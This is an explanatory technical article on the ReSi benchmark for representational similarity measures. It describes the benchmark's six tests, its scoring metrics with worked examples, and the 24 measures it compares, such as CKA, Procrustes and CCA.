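# Benchmark suites that rank representational similarity measures

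## Similarity measures and how a benchmark grades them

A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes the activations two neural networks produce for the same inputs and returns one number for how alike they are. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have proposed dozens of these measures, which often give conflicting results for the same networks. Benchmark suites are meant to show which measures are reliable by running them on networks for which researchers can argue in advance what the right answer is. The largest is the Representational Similarity benchmark, or ReSi, which Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) introduced at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

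### Representations and why people compare them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made of many artificial neurons. When the network processes a photograph, every neuron takes on a numerical value, called its activation. A layer's representation of N photographs is a matrix of activations, R, with one row for each photograph and one column for each of the layer's D neurons. A similarity measure m takes two such matrices, R and R′, whose rows stand for the same inputs in the same order, and returns a single number m(R, R′). The two layers may belong to different networks or to the same one, and many measures accept layers with different numbers of neurons. Some measures return a distance instead, with zero for a perfect match, but a distance can be used as a similarity score if its sign is reversed.

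Neurons have no fixed order, so the seventeenth neuron of one network has no particular counterpart in another, and subtracting one matrix from the other would not work. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) add in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that even when a formula produces a number, a researcher has no outside reference for judging whether it is large. Designers of measures have to decide which differences between two matrices to ignore. Most agree that reordering the columns should not change the score, and many say the same of rotating the whole cloud of points. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) recount a dispute over whether a measure should also ignore every invertible linear transformation, which can stretch and skew the cloud as well as rotate it. One side argued that the next layer could undo any such change. The other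 replied that in a layer with more neurons than there are inputs, all representations of full rank would then count as equivalent.

The survey lists studies that use these scores to examine how networks learn, how extra width and depth affect them, and how well a small network has learned from a larger one. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) gives two practical uses: finding the layers that correspond to each other in separately trained networks, and choosing parts of one network to reuse in another.

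Similarity measures are also used to test whether networks grow more alike as they get bigger. The "Platonic representation hypothesis" holds that they do, and that they are converging on a common statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that raw scores can rise with size even where no relationship exists. Wide layers give many measures a positive baseline, and searching many layers for the best match raises scores by chance. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which input went with which and recomputing the scores to see what chance alone produces. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence vanished on measures of global geometry, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours survived. The evidence for convergence therefore depended on the kind of measure. *What Converges in the Platonic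 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the general point that a rising score on one measure does not by itself show that every aspect of the geometry is converging.

### Grounding by prediction and grounding by design

There is no general ground truth for testing a similarity measure, because two networks can be similar in some respects and very different in others. Two image classifiers may both be right 90% of the time but fail on different pictures. Two others may give the same answers while one relies on an object's shape and the other on its texture. Networks can also differ in their training data or in how well they cope with noise. A benchmark therefore has to choose which kind of similarity to test for and defend that choice. ReSi does this in two ways.

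*Grounding by prediction* treats the difference between two models' accuracy or outputs as the true difference between their representations. It assumes that models that give different answers should also have different representations, so a good measure should assign lower similarity to pairs whose answers differ more. This approach is attractive because outputs have a clear meaning and anyone can compare them. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) calls a test of this general kind arguably more informative than sorting models by origin, because researchers often read representational similarity as a sign that two systems function alike.

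One weakness is that two models may disagree because of the classifier's last step, which turns the representation into an answer, and not because their representations differ. A deeper problem, which Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey, is that similar outputs do not imply similar representations, although different outputs do imply different representations at some layer (unless the final step accounts for the whole difference).

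In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that networks with the same outputs can have very different hidden representations. They studied a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps, which is simple enough to analyze exactly. It turns an input x into the hidden representation W₁x and then the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input but changes the hidden representation to QW₁x. For example, Q can multiply one hidden neuron's activation by ten while the next layer divides it by ten. Braun and colleagues could even choose weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, with no loss of performance on the task. A benchmark that uses grounding by prediction would treat the elephant network and an ordinary one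 as identical, and would give a lower score to a measure that detected the difference.

It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. Braun and colleagues also showed that all solutions with the smallest possible weights have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and that networks robust to noise in their weights have to use representations that reflect the task. If ordinary training leads to such solutions, outputs and representations will be more closely tied than the elephant example suggests, but the proof does not establish how often it does.

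*Grounding by design* uses relationships known in advance, rather than model outputs, as the standard. The experimenter trains groups of models under different conditions, such as correct or random labels, and requires that two models from the same group score as more alike than two from different groups. Another option is to require that neighbouring layers of one network score as more alike than distant ones. Only comparisons between scores count, so nobody has to know what a score of 0.7 means on a given measure.

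These grades are meaningful only if the training conditions produced different representations. To guard against failure, Klabunde and colleagues trained more groups of models than they needed and kept only those whose accuracies formed separate clusters. They excluded two vision architectures from one test entirely because their groups did not separate. This check is sensible, but it tests only behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that models in one group may still solve the task in different ways internally, and a measure that detected those differences would lose points for it.

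A third option is available when something outside the networks determines the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski found such a case in vowels, whose relative positions follow from two resonances of the vocal tract that ordinary signal processing can recover from a recording. They compared 27 representations of speech with the resulting vowel map in fifteen languages. The gap between trained models and plain spectral features, the effect of interest, was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. ReSi varies the measure but holds the test inputs for each dataset fixed, so its scores don't measure this source of variation. External references of this kind are rare, which is why most benchmarks rely on prediction or design.

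### What ReSi contains

Before ReSi, comparative studies had covered only a few popular measures. Frances Ding and colleagues, whose 2021 work ReSi partly follows, tested three. Researchers who proposed new measures often introduced a new quality criterion too and ignored earlier ones, which made it hard to tell whether a newer measure was better or had only been judged by a different criterion.

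Klabunde and colleagues put 24 measures through the same six tests, on 14 network architectures and seven datasets from three domains:

- **Graphs.** Four architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and P-GNN) classify the nodes of a network of links. Two of the datasets, Cora and OGBN-Arxiv, consist of papers that cite each other, and the third, Flickr, of photographs with shared properties.
- **Language.** BERT, its variant ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 classify text. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews with a positive or negative label, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences with a label for whether the second follows from the first.
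- **Vision.** Three ResNets, two VGGs and two vision transformers sort photographs into 100 classes, on ImageNet100 and CIFAR-100.

In every test except the one that compares layers, the representation comes from the last hidden layer, just before the classifier. The benchmark uses this layer because the model's answers derive directly from it, so the model's behaviour is evidence about what the layer encodes. As a result, five of the six tests give no direct evidence on how the measures perform on earlier layers.

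Several tests use models that differ only in their training seed, the random number that fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The table lists all six tests.

| Test | Grounding | What ReSi compares | What a good measure should show | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation to Accuracy Difference | Prediction | Ten models that differ only in seed | Lower similarity where accuracies lie further apart | Spearman correlation |
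| 2. Correlation to Output Difference | Prediction | The same ten models | Lower similarity where individual predictions differ more | Spearman correlation |
| 3. Label Randomization | Design | Groups of five models, with different shares of random training labels | Higher similarity within groups than between them | AUPRC, conformity rate |
| 4. Shortcut Affinity | Design | Groups of five models, trained with a planted clue that gives away the label more or less reliably | Higher similarity within groups than between them | AUPRC, conformity rate |
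| 5. Augmentation | Design | Groups of five models, trained on data with different amounts of distortion | Higher similarity within groups than between them | AUPRC, conformity rate |
| 6. Layer Monotonicity | Design | Layers of a single model | Lower similarity between layers that lie further apart | Spearman correlation, conformity rate |

The code and trained models are public, so anyone who develops a new measure can test it on the same models. Khandait and Gerken (2026) did this with their own measures in *From Layers to Networks*.

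### Spearman correlation

In the prediction tests, ten models form 45 pairs. Each pair has a similarity score and a difference in behaviour. In Test 1, that difference is the gap in accuracy. Test 2 uses two measures of difference. Output disagreement is the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart their predicted class probabilities are.

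Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity should go down as the accuracy gap between two models goes up, so a good measure has a negative raw correlation. Suppose three models have accuracies of 90%, 88% and 83%. The gaps are 2 points between the first and second, 5 between the second and third, and 7 between the first and third. A measure that scores these pairs at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 orders them correctly, with a raw correlation of −1. Swapping the last two scores would change the correlation to −0.5. ReSi presents its results so that higher is always better, which makes these values 1 and 0.5.

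Only the order counts, so scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10 would also have earned full marks, and measures with quite different scales can be compared fairly. For most measures, ReSi's tables mark a correlation as statistically significant from about 0.3. That threshold calls for some caution because the 45 pairs come from only ten models. Each model appears in nine pairs, so one unusual model can shift many scores together.

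### Conformity rate and AUPRC, with a worked example

For the group tests, the simpler score is the conformity rate. Take a model R, a second model R′ from its own group and a model R* from another group. The requirement is

m(R, R*) < m(R, R′),

where higher values of m mean more similar. The conformity rate is the share of all such comparisons in which the inequality holds. A measure whose scores have nothing to do with the groups would get about half of them right.

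Consider two groups of two models, A1 and A2 in one and B1 and B2 in the other. They form six pairs, two within a group and four across. Let an imaginary measure give these scores, from highest to lowest:

| Pair | Score | Same group? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A2 | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| A1–B1 | 0.7 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B1–B2 | 0.6 | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| A1–B2 | 0.5 | no | 2/4 | 2/2 |
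| A2–B1 | 0.4 | no | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| A2–B2 | 0.3 | no | 2/6 | 2/2 |

Each of the four models has one partner and two outsiders, which makes eight comparisons. A1's score with its partner is 0.9, higher than its scores of 0.7 and 0.5 with the outsiders. A2's partner score is also 0.9, higher than 0.4 and 0.3. B1's partner score of 0.6 is higher than its 0.4 with A2 but lower than its 0.7 with A1. B2's partner score of 0.6 is higher than 0.5 and 0.3. The partner scores higher than the outsider in seven of the eight comparisons, so the conformity rate is 0.875.

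Klabunde and colleagues note that the balance of same-group and cross-group pairs can bias this rate, so they add the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which treats the similarity score as a detector of same-group pairs. At each position in the list, the detector labels every pair from the top down to that position "same group". *Precision* is the share of those labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all same-group pairs found so far. The last two columns of the table show both. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 if all same-group pairs come first.

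Average precision, a common way to compute the area, averages the precision at each point where a same-group pair appears. Here the precision is 1 at the first same-group pair and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83.

Two sets of similarity values can have the same conformity rate but different AUPRCs, because mistakes near the top of the list lower the AUPRC more. If A1–B1 rises from 0.7 to 0.95, a wrong pair heads the list, the conformity rate drops to 6/8, and the AUPRC drops to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.58. If A1–B1 stays at 0.7 and B1–B2 falls to 0.45 instead, the conformity rate is again 6/8, but the AUPRC is (1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

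### What counts as a good AUPRC

The chance level is 0.5 for the conformity rate, but for AUPRC it depends on the number of groups. If a measure's scores are unrelated to the groups, its list is in random order, and the pairs above any cut-off are a random sample of all pairs. If a share π of all pairs belong to the same group, then on average a share π of the sample does too. Precision therefore stays at π on average as recall goes from 0 to 1, and the area under the curve is π.

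Most of ReSi's group tests use three groups of five models. The fifteen models form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, of which 3 × (5 × 4 / 2) = 30 are within the same group, so chance is 30/105, or about 0.29. With two groups, 20 of 45 pairs are within the same group, so chance is about 0.44.

The score also cannot fall to zero. The worst possible measure ranks all 75 cross-group pairs first. The first same-group pair is then in position 76, at a precision of 1/76, the next is at 2/77, and so on to 30/105. The average of these thirty fractions is about 0.16. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) derives a general formula for this floor, 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π, which depends only on π.

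| Groups of five | Pairs | Same-group pairs | Worst possible | Chance | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 105 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Two | 45 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1 |

The chance values in the table are slightly too low for short lists if the area is computed as average precision. Average precision samples precision only at positions where a same-group pair appears, which biases it upward. Random shuffles then average about 0.31 with three groups and 0.49 with two, so a score a few hundredths above the table's value does not show that a measure beats chance.

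Three cases, all in the language domain, have only two groups: SmolLM2 in the label test, and BERT on SST2 and ALBERT on MNLI in the augmentation test. An AUPRC of 0.45 is no better than guessing in these cases, but would be a modest success with three groups. Boyd and colleagues recommend rescaling each score by subtracting the worst possible score and dividing by the difference between the best and worst possible scores. A raw score of 0.60 then becomes 0.52 with three groups and 0.46 with two. ReSi reports raw areas, so readers have to rescale them themselves. Very low scores are also informative. A few measures in ReSi's tables score 0.17 or 0.18 on tests with three groups, which is far below chance and almost the minimum possible score. These measures gave nearly every cross-group pair a higher similarity than the pairs from the same group.

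## The 24 measures in the ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues sort ReSi's 24 measures into six families. Two measures use canonical correlation, eight align one representation with the other, six compare tables of similarities between inputs, three compare nearest neighbours, two compare topology, and three compare a summary statistic. Each measure compares just two layers, while some newer measures use several layers at once.

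### Changes that a measure ignores

A measure is *invariant* to a change if making that change to either matrix leaves the score the same. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues define six groups of changes that designers of measures commonly want to ignore:

- *Order*: reordering the columns of R.
- *Rotation*: turning or reflecting the whole cloud of points, R → RQ for an orthogonal matrix Q. Distances and angles between inputs stay the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case.
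- *Scale*: multiplying every activation by the same positive number. Angles stay the same, and all distances change by the same factor.
- *Shift*: adding the same vector to every row. Distances stay the same, but angles measured from the origin change.
- *Linear*: R → RA for any invertible matrix A. This includes rotation and scale, but in general preserves neither distances nor angles.
- *Affine*: a linear change and a shift together.

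Preprocessing can add invariances that a formula lacks. Subtracting each column's mean ("centring the columns") makes a measure ignore shifts, and dividing the whole matrix by its overall size makes it ignore scale. The last column of the table describes each measure as ReSi runs it, mostly with the preprocessing its inventors recommended.

| Family | Measure | How it scores two representations | Ignores |
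|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | Weighted average of correlations between matched combinations of neurons | Order, scale, shift |
| | Singular value CCA (SVCCA) | Plain average of such correlations, after dropping the weakest directions | Rotation, scale, shift |
| Alignment | Orthogonal Procrustes (OrthProc) | Distance that remains after the best rotation | Rotation, scale, shift |
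| | Orthogonal angular shape metric (AngShape) | Angle that remains after the best rotation | Rotation, scale, shift |
| | Procrustes size-and-shape distance (ProcDist) | Distance that remains after the best rotation, with no rescaling | Rotation, shift |
| | Permutation Procrustes (PermProc) | Distance that remains after the best reordering of neurons | Order |
| | Aligned cosine similarity (AlignCos) | Average cosine between an input's two rows after the best rotation | Rotation, scale |
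| | Hard correlation match (HardCorr) | Average correlation between neurons paired one to one | Order, scale, shift |
| | Soft correlation match (SoftCorr) | The same, but a neuron may have several partners | Order, scale, shift |
| | Linear regression (LinReg) | Share of one representation's variance that a linear map from the other predicts | Rotation, scale, shift |
| Similarity matrix (RSM) | Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Cosine between two tables of dot products | Rotation, scale, shift |
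| | Distance correlation (DistCorr) | Correlation between two centred tables of distances | Rotation, scale, shift |
| | Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Rank correlation between two tables of correlations | Order, scale |
| | RSM norm difference (RSMDiff) | Size of the difference between two tables of distances | Rotation, shift |
| | Eigenspace overlap score (EOS) | Overlap between the spaces that the two sets of neurons span | Linear |
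| | GULP | How differently linear regressions on the two representations can predict | Affine, apart from the effects of row scaling |
| Neighbours | Jaccard similarity (Jaccard) | Overlap between an input's two sets of nearest neighbours | Rotation, scale |
| | Second-order cosine similarity (2nd-Cos) | Agreement on how close an input is to each of its neighbours | Rotation, scale |
| | Rank similarity (RankSim) | Agreement on the order of shared neighbours | Rotation, scale |
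| Topology | IMD score (IMD) | Difference in how heat would spread over two neighbour graphs | Rotation, scale, shift |
| | Representation topology divergence (RTD) | Difference in how inputs join into clusters as a distance limit rises | Rotation, scale, shift |
| Statistic | Magnitude difference (MagDiff) | Difference in the length of the average row | Rotation |
| | Concentricity difference (ConcDiff) | Difference in the average cosine between a row and the average row | Rotation, scale |
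| | Uniformity difference (UnifDiff) | Difference in how evenly the rows spread out | Rotation, shift |

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from the 1930s for comparing two sets of variables. It looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in one network that rises and falls, across the inputs, together with a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. PWCCA works as follows:

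1. Centre the columns of R and R′.
2. Find weights w and w′ for which Rw and R′w′ have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁.
3. Repeat, requiring each new combination to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network. This gives a series of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … ρ_D.
4. Give each correlation a weight that reflects how much of R it accounts for. The raw weight is αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨Rwᵢ, Rⱼ⟩|, the sum of the absolute dot products between the combination Rwᵢ and every column Rⱼ of R. Divide the raw weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
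5. Return Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1.

PWCCA takes its weights from R alone, so swapping the two representations can change the score. Reordering the neurons does not change it, because step 4 adds up a term for every neuron, although the survey's table lists PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order. Rotation does affect the score, because it changes a sum of absolute values.

SVCCA removes weak directions before applying CCA. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the cloud of points varies most, then keeps only as many as it needs to explain 99% of the variance, treating the remaining 1% as noise. Without this step, CCA would give the faintest direction the same weight as the strongest. SVCCA then takes the unweighted average of the canonical correlations.

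### Alignment

The measures in this family move one representation as close as possible to the other and score what remains. They differ in which moves they allow. Orthogonal Procrustes allows rotations and reflections:

1. Centre the columns of both matrices.
2. Divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm ‖R‖, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Both matrices then have size 1.
3. Find the orthogonal matrix Q that makes ‖RQ − R′‖ as small as possible.
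4. Return that smallest value as a distance.

Step 3 has an exact solution. Expanding the square gives

‖RQ − R′‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2 tr(QᵀRᵀR′),

and only the last term depends on Q. The matrix RᵀR′ is the *cross-covariance* (up to a constant factor), which records how strongly each neuron of one network varies with each neuron of the other. Any matrix has a set of *singular values* s₁, s₂, …, which give its strength along a series of perpendicular directions. The best rotation raises the trace to the sum of the singular values of RᵀR′. Mathematicians call this sum the nuclear norm. With both matrices at size 1, write n for it. It lies between 0 and 1, and the Procrustes distance is

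OrthProc = √(2 − 2n).

The angular shape metric uses the same preprocessing and the same rotation but reports an angle:

AngShape = arccos n.

Both expressions fall as n rises from 0 to 1, so the two measures always put pairs in the same order. The normalized representations are points on a sphere of radius 1, where AngShape is the length of the arc between two points and OrthProc is the length of the straight chord. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) gives the general form of this relationship. ReSi's scores all depend only on order, so the two measures must get the same scores. Their rows agree in all 18 columns of the example results that Klabunde and colleagues print for one model in each domain. ReSi therefore tests at most 23 distinct ways of ordering pairs.

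The Procrustes size-and-shape distance skips step 2 and is otherwise the same. If the centred matrices have sizes a and b, it equals

ProcDist = √(a² + b² − 2abn).

When every representation has the same size a, this reduces to a√(2 − 2n), which again gives the same order as Orthogonal Procrustes. The two can disagree only when some networks have larger activations overall than others, which happens often enough in ReSi to change the results substantially.

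The remaining alignment measures allow a narrower or wider range of transformations. Permutation Procrustes can only reorder neurons, and ReSi does not centre or scale its inputs, so it has the fewest invariances of the 24 measures. The two correlation matches also pair up neurons but compare them by correlation, which removes differences in each neuron's average and spread. Linear regression allows any linear map from one representation to the other. It is asymmetric because a detailed representation may predict a simple one much better than the simple one predicts it.

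### Tables of similarities between inputs

The six measures in this family avoid matching neurons at all. Most of them build a representational similarity matrix (RSM) for each network, a table with one row and one column for every input, and compare the two tables. Linear CKA does this in three steps:

1. Centre the columns of R and R′.
2. Compute K = RRᵀ and K′ = R′R′ᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the rows for inputs i and j. It is large and positive if both lie far from the centre in the same direction.
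3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and return the cosine of the angle between the lists, CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

A value of 1 means that the tables are the same up to a common factor.

Distance correlation replaces dot products with distances:

1. Compute the straight-line distance between every two rows of R, and do the same for R′.
2. Centre each table by subtracting its row means and column means and adding back the overall mean.
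3. Multiply the two centred tables entry by entry and average the products.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the same quantity computed for each table with itself.

If step 1 used squared distances, the result would be exactly linear CKA, because centring a table of squared distances gives −2 times the centred table of dot products. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so distance correlation depends less than linear CKA on the inputs that lie furthest apart. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves distance correlation unchanged, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction in step 4 equally, although the survey lists the measure as sensitive to scale.

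RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with each other and with models. ReSi's version has these steps:

1. Compute the Pearson correlation between every two rows of R, treating each row as a list of D activations.
2. Keep the entries below the diagonal, one for each pair of inputs. The 5,000 test images of ImageNet100 give 12,497,500 of them.
3. Do the same for R′, and return the Spearman correlation between the two lists.

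RSA is unaffected by shifts only if every neuron gets the same constant, although the survey lists it as unaffected by shifts in general. Adding a large constant to one neuron makes all rows similar and changes the correlations between them.

*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step. The result does not cover ReSi's version of RSA, because that version compares ranks. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* (Williams, 2025) leaves out rank-based variants because they are hard to analyze mathematically.

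RSM norm difference subtracts one table of distances from the other and measures the size of the difference. It has no upper limit, and two networks whose activations form the same shape will score as different if one network's activations are twice as large.

EOS and GULP belong to this family in name, but their formulas are close to CCA. EOS takes the space that a network's neurons span and measures its overlap with the other network's space. Apart from centring, that overlap is the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by the number of neurons. GULP asks how far apart the predictions of two regression models can be if one uses R and the other R′. It has a setting, λ, that penalizes large regression weights. ReSi sets λ to 0, and the formula then simplifies to

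GULP = √(D + D′ − 2Σᵢρᵢ²).

For networks of equal width, GULP and EOS would order all pairs identically if they used the same preprocessing. GULP also rescales each row, but the two measures should still give similar results.

Alignment measures and similarity-matrix measures are also less distinct than the classification suggests. Harvey and colleagues proved that the cosine of the angular shape metric equals normalized Bures similarity, which uses only the two tables of dot products. Those tables are therefore enough to compute the Procrustes distance, without finding a rotation or using individual neurons' activations.

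### Neighbours, topology and summary statistics

Neighbourhood measures keep only local information. Jaccard similarity works like this:

1. For each input i, find the k other inputs whose rows have the highest cosine similarity to its row in R. Call this set N(i).
2. Find the corresponding set N′(i) in R′.
3. Divide the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one, |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / |N(i) ∪ N′(i)|.
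4. Average over all inputs.

ReSi compares each input's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) in the two networks. If five neighbours are shared, the two sets contain 15 different inputs in total, and the score for that input is 5/15, or 0.33. Only the ten nearest neighbours affect the score, so two networks can arrange distant clusters differently and still get a perfect score. Because ReSi measures closeness by cosine without centring, shifting all of a network's representations by the same vector can change which inputs count as neighbours. Some earlier researchers used straight-line distance, which such a shift doesn't change.

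Rank similarity also measures whether the shared neighbours come in the same order, with more weight on the closest. Because it uses only shared neighbours, it can be high even when there are very few of them. For each input, second-order cosine similarity takes all its neighbours in either network and compares how close they are to it in each.

The two topological measures assume that the points lie near some lower-dimensional surface and use graphs to describe it. RTD links inputs that lie closer together than a limit α. At a small α most inputs are unlinked, and as α rises they join into larger groups. RTD compares the graph of one representation with a graph that links inputs if they are close in at least one of the two representations, and adds up the ranges of α over which the two graphs have different numbers of groups. It then swaps the representations, repeats the calculation and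 averages the two results. IMD links each input to its nearest neighbours in a representation and calculates how quickly heat would spread through the resulting graph. The score is the largest gap between the two representations' heat curves, with very short and very long times given less weight.

A descriptive statistic reduces each representation to one number before any comparison takes place. For magnitude, the calculation is:

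1. Average the rows of R to get the mean row.
2. Take its length, ‖(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ‖.
3. Do the same for R′ and return the absolute difference.

Concentricity and uniformity follow the same pattern with different numbers in step 2. Unlike the other twenty measures, these three and IMD do not use the fact that matching rows of R and R′ stand for the same input, so shuffling the inputs of one network would leave their scores unchanged. Two networks could represent completely different pairs of photographs as similar and still score as identical. When one of these measures does well in a ReSi test, the tested difference therefore shows up in the overall shape or size of the cloud.

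### A worked example with four inputs

In a representation with two neurons, each input is a point on a plane. In this example, four inputs form a rectangle. The first variant of this representation flattens the rectangle to a line, the second doubles its height, and the third moves it ten units to the right.

| Input | Original | Flattened | Stretched | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (13, 1) |
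| 2 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (3, −2) | (13, −1) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 2) | (7, 1) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, −2) | (7, −1) |

The cross-covariance of the original with the flattened variant has singular values 36 and 0. With the stretched variant they are 36 and 8. The sum of the squared entries is 40 for the original, 36 for the flattened variant and 52 for the stretched one. For Procrustes, this gives

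- flattened: n = (36 + 0) / √(40 × 36) = 0.949, a distance of 0.320
- stretched: n = (36 + 8) / √(40 × 52) = 0.965, a distance of 0.265.

For CKA, the top of the fraction equals the sum of the *squared* singular values. The sizes of the tables of dot products are √(36² + 4²) = 36.2 for the original, 36 for the flattened variant and √(36² + 16²) = 39.4 for the stretched one. This gives

- flattened: CKA = (36² + 0²) / (36.2 × 36) = 0.994
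- stretched: CKA = (36² + 8²) / (36.2 × 39.4) = 0.953.

Jaccard similarity has to use k = 1 here because there are only four inputs. In the original, inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours by cosine, and so are 3 and 4. Flattening and stretching do not change these pairs. After the shift, all four points lie to the right of the origin. The angle between inputs 1 and 3 is now smaller than the angle between 1 and 2, and every input has a new nearest neighbour.

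| Compared with the original | Flattened | Stretched | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (similarity) | 0.994 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Distance correlation (similarity) | 0.964 | 0.954 | 1 |
| PWCCA (similarity) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard, one neighbour (similarity) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (distance) | 0.320 | 0.265 | 0 |
| Size-and-shape distance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Magnitude difference (distance) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

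CKA ranks the flattened variant as closer to the original than the stretched variant is, and Procrustes gives the opposite ranking. Jaccard similarity scores both as perfect matches. CKA and Procrustes score the shifted variant as identical to the original, but its Jaccard similarity to the original is zero.

The other rows follow from the invariances. Doubling one neuron's activations is an invertible linear change, which leaves every canonical correlation at 1, so PWCCA gives the stretched variant a perfect score. PWCCA weights the original's two directions at 0.75 and 0.25, and flattening removes one of them, so that direction contributes nothing to the score. The size-and-shape distance is 2 for both variants because each of the four points has moved by one unit. After dividing by overall size, the stretched variant is closer to the original than the flattened one.

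### Why CKA and Procrustes disagree

The example shows the general reason for the disagreement. Both measures depend on the singular values s₁, s₂, … of the cross-covariance. After centring,

n = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖R‖ ‖R′‖)

CKA = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖).

The CKA formula follows from its definition because multiplying the two tables of dot products entry by entry and summing the results gives tr(RRᵀR′R′ᵀ), which equals ‖RᵀR′‖², the sum of the squared singular values. Squaring increases the weight of the strongest shared directions. In the stretched variant, the weaker direction contributes 8 of 44 (18%) to the Procrustes sum, but only 64 of 1,360 (5%) to the CKA sum. A variant that loses this direction entirely therefore scores only slightly lower on CKA.

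CCA and CKA are at opposite extremes in how much they weight directions by variance. Suppose two networks share two directions perfectly, and one direction has nine times the variance of the other. A plain average of canonical correlations weights the two directions equally, while Procrustes weights them 9 to 1 and CKA 81 to 1.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a reference dataset, tracking how well it reproduced each of the reference's principal components. The strongest component appeared first whether they maximized CKA or angular Procrustes similarity, but the second appeared at much lower scores with angular Procrustes than with CKA. They also compared four versions of the reference that differed in the strength of the second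 component. CKA captured both components when their variances were about equal but neglected the second when it was weak.

Weak components can carry important information. Cloos and colleagues optimized synthetic data until its CKA with one set of monkey recordings was almost 1, but they still could not decode the task variable from it as accurately as from the recordings. When they optimized CKA and Procrustes similarity together on one dataset, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa. Harvey and colleagues found only a loose relationship between CKA and normalized Bures similarity, and did not expect them to be interchangeable in practice.

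These findings favour Procrustes for anyone who wants a high score to mean that little is missing. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) supports this use with a proof that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalized representations sets upper and lower limits on the average difference between their linear decoders. The argument for CKA is that faint directions may be mostly noise, which is also why SVCCA discards them. Whether they are depends on the network and the question, so neither measure is always the right choice.

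### Settings that ReSi holds fixed

Many of the measures need further choices before anyone can compute them. Klabunde and colleagues largely followed the recommendations of the original papers and used one setting for each:

| Measure | Setting in ReSi |
|---|---|
| CKA | Linear kernel, computed on all inputs at once |
| RSA | Pearson correlation within each representation, Spearman correlation between the two tables |
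| Distance correlation, RSM norm difference | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance |
| SVCCA | Enough components to explain 99% of the variance |
| GULP | No regularization (λ = 0) |
| Jaccard, rank and second-order cosine similarity | Ten neighbours, by cosine similarity |
| IMD | 8,000 approximation steps, five repetitions |
| RTD | Ten random samples of 500 inputs |
| Uniformity | t = 2, which sets how quickly the influence of distant pairs fades |

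They did not vary these settings or the preprocessing, and they name both as future work. A grade in ReSi therefore applies only to one version of a measure. CKA has many versions. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed 12 names to distinguish the variants in code from five research groups. The variants differ in the kernel (the function that fills in the table of similarities), in how they estimate the dependence between tables, and in whether they report a cosine or an angle. On the same pair of synthetic datasets, the scores varied widely, and no simple change of scale converted one variant into another. Replacing a cosine with its angle would not affect a grade in ReSi, since the order of pairs stays the same, but a different kernel or estimator could.

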